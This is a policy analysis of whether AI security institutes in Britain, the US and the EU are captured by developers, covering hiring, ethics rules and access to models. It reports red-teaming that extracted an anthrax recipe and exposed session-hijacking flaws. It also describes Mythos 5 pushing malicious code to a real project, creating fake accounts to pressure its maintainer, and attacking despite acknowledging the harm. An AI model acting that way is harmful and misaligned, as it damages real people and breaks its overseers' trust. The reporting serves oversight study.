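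These private arrangements could also affect the government bodies. METR is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Officials at both may therefore learn about the developers partly from people who depend on the developers' goodwill.

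## Who works at the AI institutes, and where they came from and went

The American institute's first leaders came mostly from government and universities. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic policy adviser to President Biden, TIME reported, and its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from NIST itself, according to MeriTalk. Five more people joined the leadership in April 2024. FedScoop described them as serving officials, academics from Stanford and the University of Southern California, and a former OpenAI manager, Paul Christiano. On these accounts, Christiano was the only one of the seven who came from a frontier developer, and he had left OpenAI three years earlier to found a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

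The Trump administration also chose a former official to lead CAISI. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, it dropped Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, and in April 2026 chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

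In Britain, people from the developers have held more of the senior technical posts. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team, according to the AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who became research director and later chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). In an early progress report, the AI Safety Institute counted the people who had left industry to join it among "the most exciting things" about building the organization.

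The British institute's directors, by contrast, have come from government. Oliver Ilott, the first, moved to a more senior post in the parent department. His successor, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a startup founder and longtime government adviser, replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

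Two of the institutes' early leaders came from government and later took jobs at Anthropic. Kelly is now its head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a government policy adviser who helped found the British institute, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The event listings in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) show that he was working on international policy at Anthropic by November 2025. Irving, who had spent years at developers, left government for a new nonprofit, as he explained in *Reflections on AISI*. A ban on hiring from developers would have excluded Irving but would not have prevented Kelly or Rajkumar from moving to Anthropic.

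| Person | Came from | Post | Went to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House | US director, February 2024 to February 2025 | Anthropic | Concordia |
| Chris Fall | Energy Department, in Trump's first term | US director, April to July 2026 | Not known | Bennet |
| Oliver Ilott | Civil service | UK director, 2023 to 2025 | Parent department | Transformer |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | UK interim director, 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ | UKTN |
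| Henry de Zoete | Government adviser and startup founder | UK director since August 2026 | In post | UKTN |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK chief technology officer; also the prime minister's AI adviser from August 2025 | In post in mid-2026 | AI Security Institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK research director, then chief scientist, April 2024 to 2026 | Nonprofit; still advises the institute | *Reflections on AISI* |
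| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Government policy adviser | UK co-founder, 2023 to August 2024 | Anthropic | GovAI |

The careers of European AI Office staff are harder to trace. The Office's first director, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving Commission official, but the EU's staff directory lists managers' names and posts without their careers and leaves out most of the specialists below them. This is unfortunate because the studies of older regulators apply more closely to the Office than to the other two bodies.

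No one can calculate from public records what share of the British or American staff came from developers. The AI Security Institute says that its more than 100 technical staff have experience in "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs" but gives no breakdown. It says only that even two of its most senior scientists, Irving and the Oxford professor Chris Summerfield, have "collectively" led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Reuters could not name the three American officials who were to move to the White House. Junior testers can leave for a developer without any press coverage, and temporary staff are just as hard to trace. In 2025 the British and American bodies agreed to exchange staff, which could spread an outlook from one to the other without appearing in a list of previous employers.

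### An adviser on a developer's board

Christiano is the only senior figure known to have had close ties to developers both before and after joining an institute. He led alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He was then a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. He left the trust in April 2024 to join the American institute, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (Financial News, 2026) reports that in the mid-2010s he had lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. While Kelly led the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first two companies to agree to let it test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

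In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. News reports differed on whether he had left the government. The foundation says he remains a senior technical adviser at the American center and will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations."

The second half of that promise matters because an adviser could help OpenAI by being hard on a rival's model. It also removes him from the work he was hired to do, which his official profile, NIST's *Paul Christiano*, described as designing and conducting tests of frontier models.

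In reply to readers' comments on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano said he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and still held none. He also confirmed publicly for the first time that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing staff. The reader who asked about the agreement said it included a promise not to disparage the company and a lifelong promise not to interfere with its relationships with staff or investors. Christiano disputed the legal and practical analysis behind that description. Whatever its force, such an agreement could restrict what a government tester says about a former employer, and a declaration of shareholdings would not reveal it.

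Nothing in Christiano's career shows that he thinks like a developer. In the same statement he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, replied that companies had "heavily captured" AI safety and that Christiano was in effect agreeing not to discuss the companies honestly. Other readers thought the statement was stark by his standards, though softer than it would have been if he had not become a director. If they are right, the appointment changed what he says in public more than what he believes, which is still a loss to the public and to a government that wants frank advice.

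Irving's account is more direct evidence of what people bring from a developer. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside the companies, which have the largest models and the deepest access to them. After two years in government, he called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders." He thinks that groupthink and shared culture lead safety teams at the companies to pursue too narrow a range of strategies. So he brought an industry belief into the institute, much as the cultural theory predicts, but lost it there, a change that a list of former employers would not show. He may be unusual, and he was about to start an independent research organization when he wrote this, which gave him a reason to value independent research.

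Developers have also hired people who had much more say over the institutes' missions than the staff did. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, now advises Anthropic. Dean Ball, who helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to Financial News. The publication also reports criticism that companies are recruiting such people to influence policy. Conflict-of-interest rules for institute staff would not apply to these moves.

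### Why the institutes hire from developers

Testing a frontier model takes unusual skills. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) described four of the British institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct questions, but it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts.

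Developers do not tell the institute how they train their top models, so hiring someone who has done that work is one of the few ways to learn how it is done. That is a good reason to recruit from the companies, but it applies more to some jobs than others. For attacking models' safeguards, at least, the institute can find very capable people who have never worked for a developer. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the team that does this, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. His team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips.

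The UK institute cannot compete with the developers on pay. Apart from senior leaders, staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many gave up company packages worth millions of dollars. A $2 million package would be worth about ten times that maximum salary if it covered one year, or about two and a half times as much per year if spread over four.

A pay gap this large affects who applies. People who accept such a cut probably care about the work, which should make them harder to sway with money. They also know what they could earn by going back, and some told The New York Times that they saw the job as a government "tour of duty." Senior people have left quickly. Kelly stayed a year, Beaumont about a year and Irving about two. An institute with this much turnover always has staff thinking about their next job, including those who came from universities or the civil service.

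Institutes can also lose whole groups of specialists. Irving's nonprofit, Resolution, recruited researchers from the British institute's alignment team, which had run a £30 million research program, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. The institute lost expertise without any developer gaining it.

### Fellowships and the donors behind them

Fellowships offer a way into the institutes for people who have never worked at a developer. The largest programs include those of GovAI, a research organization in London that hosted about 80 fellows for three months each in 2025. About 18,000 people applied, nearly twice as many as the year before. GovAI says fellows from that year went on to the British institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among other places. It also says about 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship.

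A tester and the company employee they deal with may therefore have trained together. GovAI also lends researchers to government, including to the department that housed the British institute, and advises developers on their safety policies. One of its senior staff was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In November 2025 it held an event in London on the two years since the first AI safety summit. The speakers and panelists included the minister responsible for the institute; Leung; a Google DeepMind scientist; Rajkumar, who was by then at Anthropic; and de Zoete, who became the institute's director nine months later. Such gatherings happen in any small specialist field, but they provide the repeated friendly contact that, in Kwak's account, leads officials to care what an industry thinks of them.

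GovAI's main funders are philanthropic and include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, one of the fund's chief donors, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A donor can therefore have a financial interest in a developer while helping to pay for the training of people who may later test its models. This is a reason to disclose the donor's interests, but not evidence that donors tell fellows what to think.

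Critics have attacked similar ties elsewhere. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a supposedly independent United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) found that some private evaluators had been criticized for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

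People who object to this network may have opposite fears. One is that evaluators will go easy on companies run by their friends, which would serve the industry and could contribute to capture. The other is that effective altruists, who have argued for stricter rules, will influence an institute to exaggerate the dangers. That would serve a movement, often at the industry's expense, and Carpenter and Moss's definition would not count it as capture by industry. Both kinds of influence could affect the same person, who might take extreme risks very seriously and also trust the developers' safety teams to handle them.

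### What the rules cover

Section 208 of the US federal criminal code forbids officials to work on matters that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. It also covers the finances of any organization they serve as a director or employee, or with which they are negotiating a job. Christiano would have needed a waiver to work on matters affecting OpenAI's finances once he joined the foundation's board, because the foundation owns a large stake in the company.

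The American rules are looser about past employers and about what officials do after they leave. Federal ethics standards generally keep officials off matters involving an organization they worked for within the past year, unless their agency authorizes it. Christiano joined the institute three years after leaving OpenAI. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter involving that company if they worked on the matter personally and substantially while in office. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. These rules don't stop officials from joining a developer the day after they leave government and advising it behind the scenes.

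British civil servants must declare any shareholdings they could benefit from through their official position, and their department can tell them to sell. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake worth $100,000 in early 2023 might have grown to $22.5 million, before dilution from later funding rounds. Very few officials could ignore a sum like that, so the rule is worth having, but it is a heavy burden on people whose savings are in a former employer's shares.

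Britain also restricts the work civil servants can take after leaving. For up to two years, they may need permission to take outside work, and the government can impose a waiting period or forbid lobbying. These rules are part of their terms of employment and carry no criminal penalty.

The EU's Staff Regulations apply to officials of the AI Office. The Commission must check recruits for conflicts of interest, and officials may not hold interests in companies under its authority that could compromise their independence. For two years after leaving, they must report new jobs. The Commission can forbid a job that relates to their last three years of work and conflicts with its legitimate interests. It also normally bars former senior officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a year.

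The American, British and European rules are all weakest on hopes of a future job. Among the nursing home inspectors Makkai and Braithwaite studied, those hopes predicted sympathy for the industry better than past jobs did. The American law takes effect when an official starts negotiating for a job, and the British and European restrictions on new jobs apply mainly after the official has left, so a tester who only hopes to join a developer in two years has nothing to declare. The patent examiners who favored their future employers may not have been negotiating with them at the time.

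A waiting period only partly reduces this temptation. Suppose an official expects to spend four years at a developer, and a one-year wait would cut this to three. The wait removes a quarter of the financial gain, and with it about a quarter of the incentive to please the company. If the official can start a year later and still stay for four years, the wait removes even less. A lifetime ban would remove the incentive entirely, but it would also deter most applicants.

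### What stricter rules would cost

Stricter rules would fall hardest on the people the institutes find most difficult to recruit. A researcher from a developer has already taken a large pay cut, may have had to sell shares in a fast-growing company, and has only a few possible employers to go back to. If a two-year ban kept them from joining any of those employers, they might sensibly decide never to enter government. The institute would then depend more on developers to explain their own models, which could give the companies more influence than a few friendly former employees would. The American center is especially exposed because it has already lost staff, according to ABC News.

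This argument is weaker for junior posts. GovAI gets many applicants, which suggests that plenty of people want to work on AI policy, though most presumably can't design a test for a frontier model. An institute could recruit and train more of these people, as long as it kept enough experienced staff to teach them. It would have to accept that some would leave for developers once trained.

Governments could also pay departing staff to wait before joining an AI company. If 20 people left the British institute each year, a year's pay at the £145,000 ceiling would cost £2.9 million, or about 4% of its £66 million annual budget. Paying ten people at the same rate would take nearly a fifth of the American center's $10 million. Recruits hoping for a company salary many times larger would still lose money by waiting, so some would turn down institute jobs.

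Disclosure would be much less burdensome. For everyone who tests models or signs off on reports, an institute could publish previous employers, relevant shareholdings and any continuing obligations to a developer. It could also require staff who are seriously considering a job at a developer to tell a manager before negotiations begin, and then move them off that company's models. Staff could easily hide that they were considering a job, and those from the intelligence agencies could not always publish their careers. For most of the others, though, a register would let outsiders check whether testers who later joined a developer had treated its models differently.

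## What the institutes depend on developers for

Even an institute staffed entirely by people with no industry ties could need developers' help to do its job. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) attributed the American and British institutes' access to unreleased models to their good relations with leading companies. They also described a worry that this closeness could distort oversight and make governments less keen on binding rules. Officials may hold back for fear of losing access without sharing the companies' outlook, so dependence is a rival explanation for much of the behavior that critics attribute to cognitive capture.

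### Models, explanations, computing power and money

Pre-deployment access, meaning access to a model before its release, matters most because the developer can still change the model in response to findings. Only the developer can grant this access, although its home government may be able to block it. Without this access, an institute can test the released model as an ordinary customer, but by then the public is exposed to any flaw, and the company's terms of use may forbid the attacks testers need to try. Institutes need no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the best of these are some months behind the leading closed models.

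Testers also want versions of a model without its safeguards. If a model refuses to discuss anthrax, testers learn little about the help it could give someone who stole it or got past the refusals. Developers "frequently" give the American center such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If they stopped, testers would have to break the safeguards themselves, which takes time and may not reveal everything the model can do.

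A developer's internal documents and conversations with its engineers help testers decide where to look. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that when British testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, they could read the reasoning of the automated monitor that watches for misuse. Testers who see only a blocked answer have to guess why the attack failed. A developer can withdraw this help almost invisibly, by answering questions slowly or narrowly. An institute can then turn to the developer's published safety reports, to its own staff who used to work for the developer and, in the EU, to a legal demand for information.

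The British institute depends less on developers for computing power. It has priority access to a public computing program worth more than £1.5 billion, which it can use for open-weight models and its own experiments. But developers rarely let their most valuable models leave their own servers, so testers send their questions to the company's machines. The company can limit the number of questions, and it can read them unless it has agreed not to. A company that had seen the questions could train its next model to pass. The American agreements of 2026 allow testing in classified environments, which might reduce this risk.

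Developers also help pay for research through the British institute's Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic backed the project at its launch in July 2025, and in February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI said it would have no influence over which projects received money. If any of these donors stopped giving, the institute would have to fund fewer projects or ask taxpayers and charities for more. The grants don't pay the institute's testers, so their effect on test reports is probably small, but a manager who hopes for another donation has one more reason to stay on good terms with the donor.

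### What developers promised, and what they delivered

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, several governments and leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release. Their published statement was not binding, set no deadline and did not define access.

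In April 2024 Politico reported that the British institute was still not getting most models before release. OpenAI and Meta had not provided their forthcoming models, and Anthropic had released new ones in March without letting the institute test them first. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-deployment access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. These objections had some merit, since giving each additional government access can delay a launch and adds another place from which a model might leak.

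The first formal American agreements followed in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that let the institute receive major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST did not release the texts, and it announced no minimum testing time, confidentiality rules or right for the institute to publish its findings.

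This arrangement produced two joint British and American reports before the end of the year. The report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared four weeks after the model's release, and the report on OpenAI's o1 appeared about two weeks after that model's release. The testers had given the companies their findings before release, but the public could not read them until the models were in use.

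Access remained uneven in 2025. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months in the past. In August TIME reported that Google had given the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promises. Google said it was keeping them, and the institute had no way to settle the dispute.

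The institutes worked much more productively with OpenAI and Anthropic in joint tests that the companies described in September 2025. According to Whittaker's summary, British testers repeatedly attacked the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks online, and found more than a dozen weaknesses. American testers found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker remotely control a user's session and impersonate the user. Their trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The two institutes also found several ways around the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed their design as a result.

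These tests are good evidence that cooperation can make products safer. But most of the published detail came from the companies, and NIST (2025) referred readers to posts on company websites. A company that describes the tests of its own products can focus on the flaws it has fixed.

### Washington as gatekeeper

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the American center. The parties had renegotiated earlier arrangements to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) noted that the work still depended on developers sharing information. As in 2024, NIST announced no terms on how long the center would have access to a model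 or what it could publish.

Even less is public about the White House's unpublished framework for voluntary testing. It covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the measures testers would use or the starting date. A developer's rivals, foreign governments and the public therefore can't tell whether the developer is following the framework.

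In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of American organizations. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company did not give the model to the British institute. The institute tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, in the same week.

Politico reported a likely reason on September 24. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies." The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before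 partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's story.

By October 11 the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode shows that a developer's goodwill may not be enough. The British institute had spent three years building relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the administration's request interrupted them within weeks. Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and the American center has about an eighth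 as much funding, but the American government could still insist on going first.

### Why a critical report could be costly

A developer that dislikes a report by the American or British institute can refuse that institute's next request for a model, or grant it late and with fewer explanations. Officials can foresee this without being threatened, which gives them a reason to soften or delay a report even if they care only about public safety.

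Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a finding in full would do the public 10 units of good. The institute expects to test four more models from the same developer, and each test is worth 15. If full publication raises the chance of losing all four tests from 5% to 25%, its expected cost is 0.20 × 60, or 12, and the institute does better to keep quiet. If the chance rises only to 10%, the cost is 3 and the institute should publish. In general, publication is worthwhile when

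*B* > Δ*p* × *V*

where *B* is the benefit of publishing, Δ*p* is the increase in the chance of losing access, and *V* is the value of the access at stake.

The calculation can mislead an institute that makes it too often. Each softened report may be sensible by itself, but developers learn that mild pressure works, and the public gets a series of reports that understate the test results. *V* may also be smaller than officials think, because a future test does the public little good if the institute won't publish the result and the developer won't fix the flaw.

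An institute can more easily defend delaying publication of a finding than softening it. Security researchers routinely give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, because attackers read their reports. Once the flaw is fixed, further delay mostly helps the company. Outsiders can't tell whether a delay continued past the fix unless the institute publishes the dates on which it reported the flaw and the company fixed it.

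The evidence that the institutes have given way to developers is thin. In May 2024 the British institute published results for five leading models and found all of them highly vulnerable to basic attacks on their safeguards. It identified the models only by color, so readers couldn't tell which company had done worst. Fear of losing access would explain this, but so would reluctance to rank companies on early and fairly crude tests.

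The American center's choice of which models to name publicly may also reflect its dependence on developers. Before it stopped publishing in 2026, it had released critical assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which it could download without permission, while most of its work on unreleased American models stayed private. But Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study Chinese models and publish the results where appropriate, so political instructions explain the pattern at least as well.

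Other cases count against the argument. The American testers wrote in the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that publicly known attacks had defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. They named the model, and Anthropic kept working with both institutes. There is no well-documented case of a developer cutting off an institute to punish it for a report.

The events around Mythos 5 look most like such a case. In July 2026, during a British cybersecurity test, this Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published an incident report, and by early August the press had reported the story, for example in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. About a month later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

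The White House's request is a better explanation than retaliation. It also applied to OpenAI, and Anthropic said when it released Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. The main reason for doubt is that Astra reached the British testers in the same week, which would be surprising if the policy covered every new frontier model. But the government may have finished reviewing Astra sooner.

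On October 23, less than two weeks after news of the reversal, the British institute, AISI (2026), published a fuller investigation of the model's conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models but described the problems as particularly prominent in Mythos 5. If the institute had been mainly worried about access to Anthropic's next model, it would probably have waited longer or written something vaguer.

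This is still a fairly easy test of independence, because the incident was already public, Anthropic published its own analysis, and the institute had to explain why its test setup had let a model reach real people. A harder test would be a damaging finding known only to the institute and the developer. If the institute suppressed it, outsiders would probably never hear of it, so the known cases are likely to make the institutes look more independent than they are.

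### What developers gain by taking part

Developers have reasons to keep providing access, which lowers Δ*p*. The institutes give them free expert help, which alerted OpenAI and Anthropic to serious flaws in 2025 before criminals had exploited them, as far as anyone knows. Developers also need some of governments' classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which they can't buy, to judge whether their models are dangerous.

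Developers also have a reputational reason to cooperate, because they have publicly promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic were among seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 (SC Magazine), and both signed the White House accord described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A developer that refused to let a government test its models would have to explain itself to customers and legislators, though Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that the embarrassment can be brief.

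Developers may also see voluntary testing as a way to avoid binding law. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that in August 2024 California's legislators were about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly. OpenAI opposed the bill, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the federal testing agreement and said it was important for testing to happen at the national level. A year later OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

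This would be a form of corrosive capture, but it also gives the institutes some bargaining power, because a developer can hardly offer a federal agreement as a substitute for state law after withdrawing from it. That power lasts only while legislators might plausibly act, so a federal ban on state AI laws could weaken the American center even if the center kept its budget and staff.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. The company may want a competent tester to find its flaws, or it may want a center respectable enough to make a regulator seem unnecessary. Its position on a law giving the center power to demand models would reveal more about its motive than its support for a larger budget does.

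### Budgets and the power to compel

In 2024 the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff, by Araujo and colleagues' count. Its successor center still gets $10 million a year. More money would let the center hire testers, run more of its own experiments and build tests that don't rely on developers' methods. It would then depend less on explanations from company engineers, but it still couldn't get a model that a developer refused to hand over.

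For a time the United States had a limited legal alternative. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order before the department had finished its rules for regular reporting. Britain's Labour government said in 2024 that it would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but the institute still cannot enforce them.

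The EU has gone furthest, with powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers that refuse. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means. The Office should keep its access to a model even if it writes a critical report, because the developer has no right to withhold that access.

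The Commission's enforcement powers are too new to tell whether compelling developers gets better access than asking them, as Britain does. It is also unclear whether the Commission has formally ordered a developer to provide a model. Most leading developers, though not Meta, signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. Those that signed its safety chapter agreed to send the Office a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models by the time they release it. When developers cooperate, the British institute gets access to the model itself before release.

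The Act also applies only to models that developers place on the European market, so it would probably not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, offered only to American organizations. Such a model may be the kind that testers most need to see. A developer facing burdensome demands could delay a European release, which would protect Europeans from the model for a while but leave the Office with less to examine.

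The law also cannot make developers cooperate willingly. A company can hand over a model and the required documents while its engineers answer only the questions they are asked. The New York Fed's examiners had a legal right to information but still worried that banks would become less open with them. The AI Office will face the same problem unless its staff can interpret what they receive. Its initial funding of €46.5 million, reported by Araujo and colleagues, has to cover regulating a whole market as well as testing frontier models.

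A voluntary institute could reduce its dependence somewhat without any new law. It could publish its agreements with trade secrets removed, settle the publication date before a test begins, and list every request for access with the developer's answer. OpenAI has already agreed to let Transluce, one of its private assessors, disclose which requests OpenAI refuses, so a developer that denied a government institute the same right would have to explain why.

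## Do the institutes think like the companies? Interviews, coded texts and publications

Cognitive capture is a claim about what officials believe, which may differ from how they act. A tester who softens a report to keep access to the next model may privately disagree with it. Nobody seems to have surveyed the AI institutes' staff about their beliefs, as Veltrop and de Haan did with Dutch financial supervisors. The available evidence is less direct and consists of interviews with people who follow AI policy, texts that researchers have coded for signs of industry influence, and the institutes' own publications.

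### What policy experts saw in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* is based on 17 interviews, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, several academics, and think tank staff in the United States, Britain and the EU. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, and their list of interviewees includes nobody from an AI institute. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in American AI policy. The most common answers were:

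| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems policymakers discuss, and in what terms |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what to reveal and what to withhold |
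| Status | 7 | Policymakers defer to people they look up to |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists and what they publish |

Agenda-setting overlaps with cognitive capture because, under the preprint's definition, regulators may end up adopting the industry's goals, norms and models of risk. One British expert described workshops where companies told policymakers which AI harms were important. Others worried that voluntary company policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would become the starting point for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know them best, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics. The argument applies with some force to AI institutes, which governments created to deal with technical details.

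However, no interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as Kwak says bank regulators identified with banks. The interviewer's table prompted the experts to consider group identity, but the few who saw group loyalty at work meant loyalty to a political party or, in Europe, to a country's own AI companies. This is only weak evidence against the cognitive theory, because the experts had hardly any AI regulators to observe. The American institute was only a few months old and got its first director during the weeks of the interviews. Two of Kwak's other mechanisms did come up. Experts mentioned status in seven interviews, and some said that lobbyists and executives relied on personal relationships.

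The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Two thought it was not yet a major issue. Others expected it to become one when binding rules arrived, and one compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible experts had neither ties to the industry nor interest in a later job there. Most of their examples were of people leaving politics for companies, such as the former French minister Cédric O, who went to the AI company Mistral. These examples therefore provide little evidence about what recruits from a developer bring into government.

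Most of the interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. The interviews predate the renaming of the British institute by a year and of the American one by well over a year. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named preventing harm in 15 interviews and competitiveness in only two. Asking the institutes' current and former staff the same question would reveal more about cognitive capture than these interviews do.

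### What coded texts can show

Researchers can also look for industry influence in what people say publicly. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate influence, from lobbying to "ethics washing," and searched for them in 100 news articles. They had found 25 of the articles through their own reading, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They identified 249 instances of these patterns. The most common were attempts to shape public discussion and evasions of copyright, privacy and other existing laws. About half the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

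The total of 249 depends heavily on who chose the articles and who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. Two people coded each article independently. At first they chose the same patterns for 21 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. Some disagreement is normal with 27 patterns to choose from, but a different pair of coders could have reached a noticeably different total. Birhane and colleagues say they are not measuring how much capture occurs.

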